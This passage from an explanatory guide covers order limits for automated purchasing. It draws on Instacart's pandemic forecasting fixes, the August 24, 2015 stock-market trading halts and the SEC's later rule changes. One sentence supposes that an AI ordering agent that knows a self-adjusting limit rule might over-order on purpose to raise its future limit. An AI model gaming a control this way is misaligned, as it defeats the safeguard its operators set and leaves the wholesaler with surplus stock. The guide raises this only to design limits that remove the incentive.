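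The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a machine-learning model to predict whether a store will have a product in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy measure fell from 93 to 61 percent after mid-March. Instacart cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June, the measure had recovered to about 85 percent. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* describes a sharper cut in training data, from 30 days to a week and sometimes to three days.

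Shortening a limit's reference window in this way can cause more false stops. If demand is stable and the limit is the past maximum of daily orders, it stops about 3 percent of correct orders with 30 days of history, 12.5 percent with seven days and 25 percent with three. When demand is rising quickly, old data can cause more false stops than a short window does, so shortening the window can still be worthwhile.

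*New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a news summary, reports that the fraud detection company Featurespace had to revise its models because surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts, had become normal. It also mentions a company whose inventory prediction system broke down after a rise in bulk orders.

Shops also introduced limits on how much each customer could buy. Instacart built a tool that let retailers send it these maximum quantities, and tracked them every day for more than 25,000 stores. The limits shared out scarce goods, but they also made sales records understate demand. For example, a customer who wanted six packs of toilet paper but could buy only two was recorded as buying two.

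None of these accounts gives the number of automatic orders that a limit wrongly stopped. They show that forecasts failed and people had to step in. A limit computed from the same past data would probably have failed too.

### 1,278 trading halts in one morning and afternoon

US stock exchanges have measured what happens when many limits stop correct changes at the same time. Since 2013, they have limited how fast each share's price can move by setting a band around a reference price, which is the average price of trades in the last five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*).

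For large companies' shares, the band was 5 percent above and below the reference price for most of the day. If the price reached the edge of the band and stayed there for 15 seconds, trading in that share halted for at least five minutes.

Because the reference price follows the market, the band limits how fast a price can move more than how far. A price that rises by 1 percent a minute stays about 3 percent above the reference and can keep rising all morning. A price that rises by 3 percent a minute reaches the edge of the band within a few minutes, even if the new price is correct.

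On August 24, 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after losses on foreign markets. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange paper (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), reports 1,278 trading halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of the 1,278 halts, 1,061 affected exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. Most of the halts came in the first hour of trading.

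More than 60 percent of the halts stopped prices from rising. The band was twice as wide until 9:45, so a share that opened at $100 could fall almost to $90 without a halt. If its reference price was $90 at 9:45, it could then rise only to $94.50 before trading stopped. A quick return to $100 could trigger two halts, much as the wholesaler's clipped orders needed several steps to reach 120 cases.

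The limits also worsened each other's effects. When individual shares stopped trading, market makers found it harder to value the funds that held them, and some withdrew. Many firms' own risk limits, which US market access rules require, kept them from offering to buy more until someone overrode the limit by hand. According to Wilson and colleagues, automated trading systems probably also classified the extreme prices as data errors and shut down.

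Gerig and Murphy, economists at the SEC, found that trading halted in 302 of 1,569 funds. In a sample of 926, the quarter of funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that followed it least. A sudden jump in trading volume and a shortage of standing offers explained part of the difference. A fund's size and its usual volatility did not predict halts. An analysis of 462 funds in SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that 90 halted at least once and one halted 11 times. (The cover memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that never halted.)

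Another limit did not take effect because its input was out of date. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 would have halted the whole market. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by as much as 7.8 percent, but the published index fell by only 5.2 percent, according to an SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange.

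The wholesaler should expect its stops to come in groups too. With 1,000 products and a false-stop rate of 1 percent, it has about ten false stops in a normal week. If products varied independently, more than 20 would be very unusual. If 200 orders exceed their limits in one week, reviewing them separately would take almost 17 hours. The buyer should first look for a common cause, such as a change in demand or a broken data source. Wilson and colleagues list a similar idea for further study, a market-wide halt triggered by the number of individual halts.

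### What the exchanges changed

Many halts came from a bad first reference price. If a share had no opening trade, the exchanges used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. For a rarely traded share, those offers might be $20 and $40, giving a reference price of $30. If the share had closed at $22 the day before and traded at $22 again, it was 27 percent below the reference price even though its trading price hadn't changed.

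The SEC's *Order Approving the Tenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2016) replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price as the reference value. The exchanges had tested this on past data and found that it would have avoided most halts. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* confirmed the prediction, finding that halts became more than 75 percent less frequent. The percentage bands had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the better reference value.

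In November 2017, the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a halt. A share's main exchange must now hold an auction to find a new price before other exchanges can resume trading the share. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart, the auction continues and its permitted price range widens step by step. This reduces the risk that a share reopens at a poor price and immediately halts again.

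The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) removed the double-width bands at the opening. More than 21 percent of all halts and near-halts had occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed at 9:45, partly because traders had not updated their offers. The order also made the system permanent and required quarterly statistics, an annual review of the bands' size, and a report after a major event if the SEC asks for one.

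### How people respond to a limit

On past data, narrower opening bands would have raised the number of shares reaching the edge of their bands at the opening from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges argued that the real increase would be smaller because traders would adjust their offers to fit. The SEC accepted that nobody could test this beforehand and asked for an analysis afterwards. A replay of past orders has the same weakness for the wholesaler, because buyers and AI agents may order differently once they know the limit.

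People can react to a limit before it takes effect. On August 24, some market makers offered to buy less because they feared that the 7 percent rule would halt the whole market and leave them holding shares they could not sell. Their withdrawal made a further fall more likely.

A rule that raises the limit after each large order gives buyers a reason to order too much. If the wholesaler's buyer orders 84 cases instead of the 60 the company needs, next week's limit is 100.8. A buyer who worries about future shortages might do this deliberately, and so might an AI agent that knows the rule and has instructions never to run out. The wholesaler can remove this incentive by computing the limit from customers' demand instead of its own orders.

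Customers can also distort recorded demand by ordering more than they need. Suppose two customers each need 60 cases, but the wholesaler has only 60 and divides them in proportion to the orders. If both order 60, each receives 30. If one orders 120 instead, that customer receives 40 and the other receives 20. The wholesaler now records demand for 180 cases, although the customers need only 120. In a shortage, real demand is therefore higher than sales and may be lower than orders.

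Buyers who expect lasting growth may ask for a higher limit, much as US regulators asked drug distributors to re-examine their thresholds for buprenorphine. A request is easier to judge if it includes the expected quantity, the reason and an end date. Without an end date, a temporary exception can become permanent. If the wholesaler raises a limit to 200 cases for a December promotion and nobody lowers it, a March order mistakenly doubled from 70 cases to 140 will pass.

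An exception can affect later limits even if it ends on time. If the wholesaler orders 180 cases for the promotion, the past-maximum rule keeps the limit at 216 for the next twelve weeks. The software should store promotional orders separately and use them only for the next promotion.

### Fixed, scheduled and self-adjusting limits

The wholesaler can keep one limit until someone changes it, set different limits for different dates, or let the software recompute the limit every week.

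| | Fixed: 84 cases | Scheduled: 84 cases, 150 in December | Self-adjusting: past maximum + 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected December orders of 120 | Stops them | Lets them through | Stops the first ones |
| Unexpected, lasting rise to 120 | Stops every order until someone acts | Stops every order outside December | Catches up if clipped or corrected orders enter the history |
| Error of 600 repeated and clipped | Orders 84 every week | Orders 84, or 150 in December | Orders 20% more every week |

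A fixed limit gives the most reliable protection against a gradual error, but someone has to notice when it is out of date. A scheduled limit works for changes the company can predict. It is weakest at the moment it changes, as with the halts at 9:45. An order for 120 cases might pass on December 31 and fail a day later, so the wholesaler could lower the limit over several weeks rather than all at once.

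Self-adjusting limits differ in how quickly they adapt to new demand. Suppose demand rises to 120 cases and a buyer confirms each order, so the original quantities enter the history. The past-maximum rule stops only the first order. The median rule, which flags values far from the median, stops the first four. Its slower adjustment is useful if the large orders are mistakes.

The limit under the past-maximum rule also rises much faster than it falls. If demand returns to 50 cases after a few weeks of panic buying, the limit stays at 144 until the last order for 120 leaves the window twelve weeks later. In 2020, RetailWire raised a related concern that an automated ordering program could treat panic buying as a lasting trend and order more toilet paper just as demand dropped. A language model may correctly identify a surge as temporary, but such models sometimes mistake random variation for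 a change in demand.

Gradual faults are harder for a self-adjusting limit to catch. Splunk gives the example of a computer that normally uses 60 percent of its processing capacity. If usage rises gradually to 90 percent over several months, the threshold rises with it and never triggers an alert. Eventually, 95 percent counts as normal, and the computer has almost no capacity left for a busy period. Splunk's software therefore also monitors the thresholds and alerts staff when one has drifted a long way.

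The wholesaler could compare each limit with its value three months earlier and alert a buyer if the limit has risen by more than half. In the repeated-error example, the limit reaches 145 cases in the fourth week and triggers the alert. By then, the wholesaler has received about 306 cases but needed only 150, a much smaller surplus than after ten weeks. A real rise in demand to 120 cases would trigger the same alert, so the buyer has to check sales before deciding whether to lower the limit or accept it.

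The comparison also needs to cover a long enough period. An error that increases orders by 1 percent a week raises the limit by only about 14 percent in three months, but by 68 percent in a year. Also comparing the limit with its value a year earlier would catch this, but it would also trigger more alerts for products whose sales are genuinely growing.
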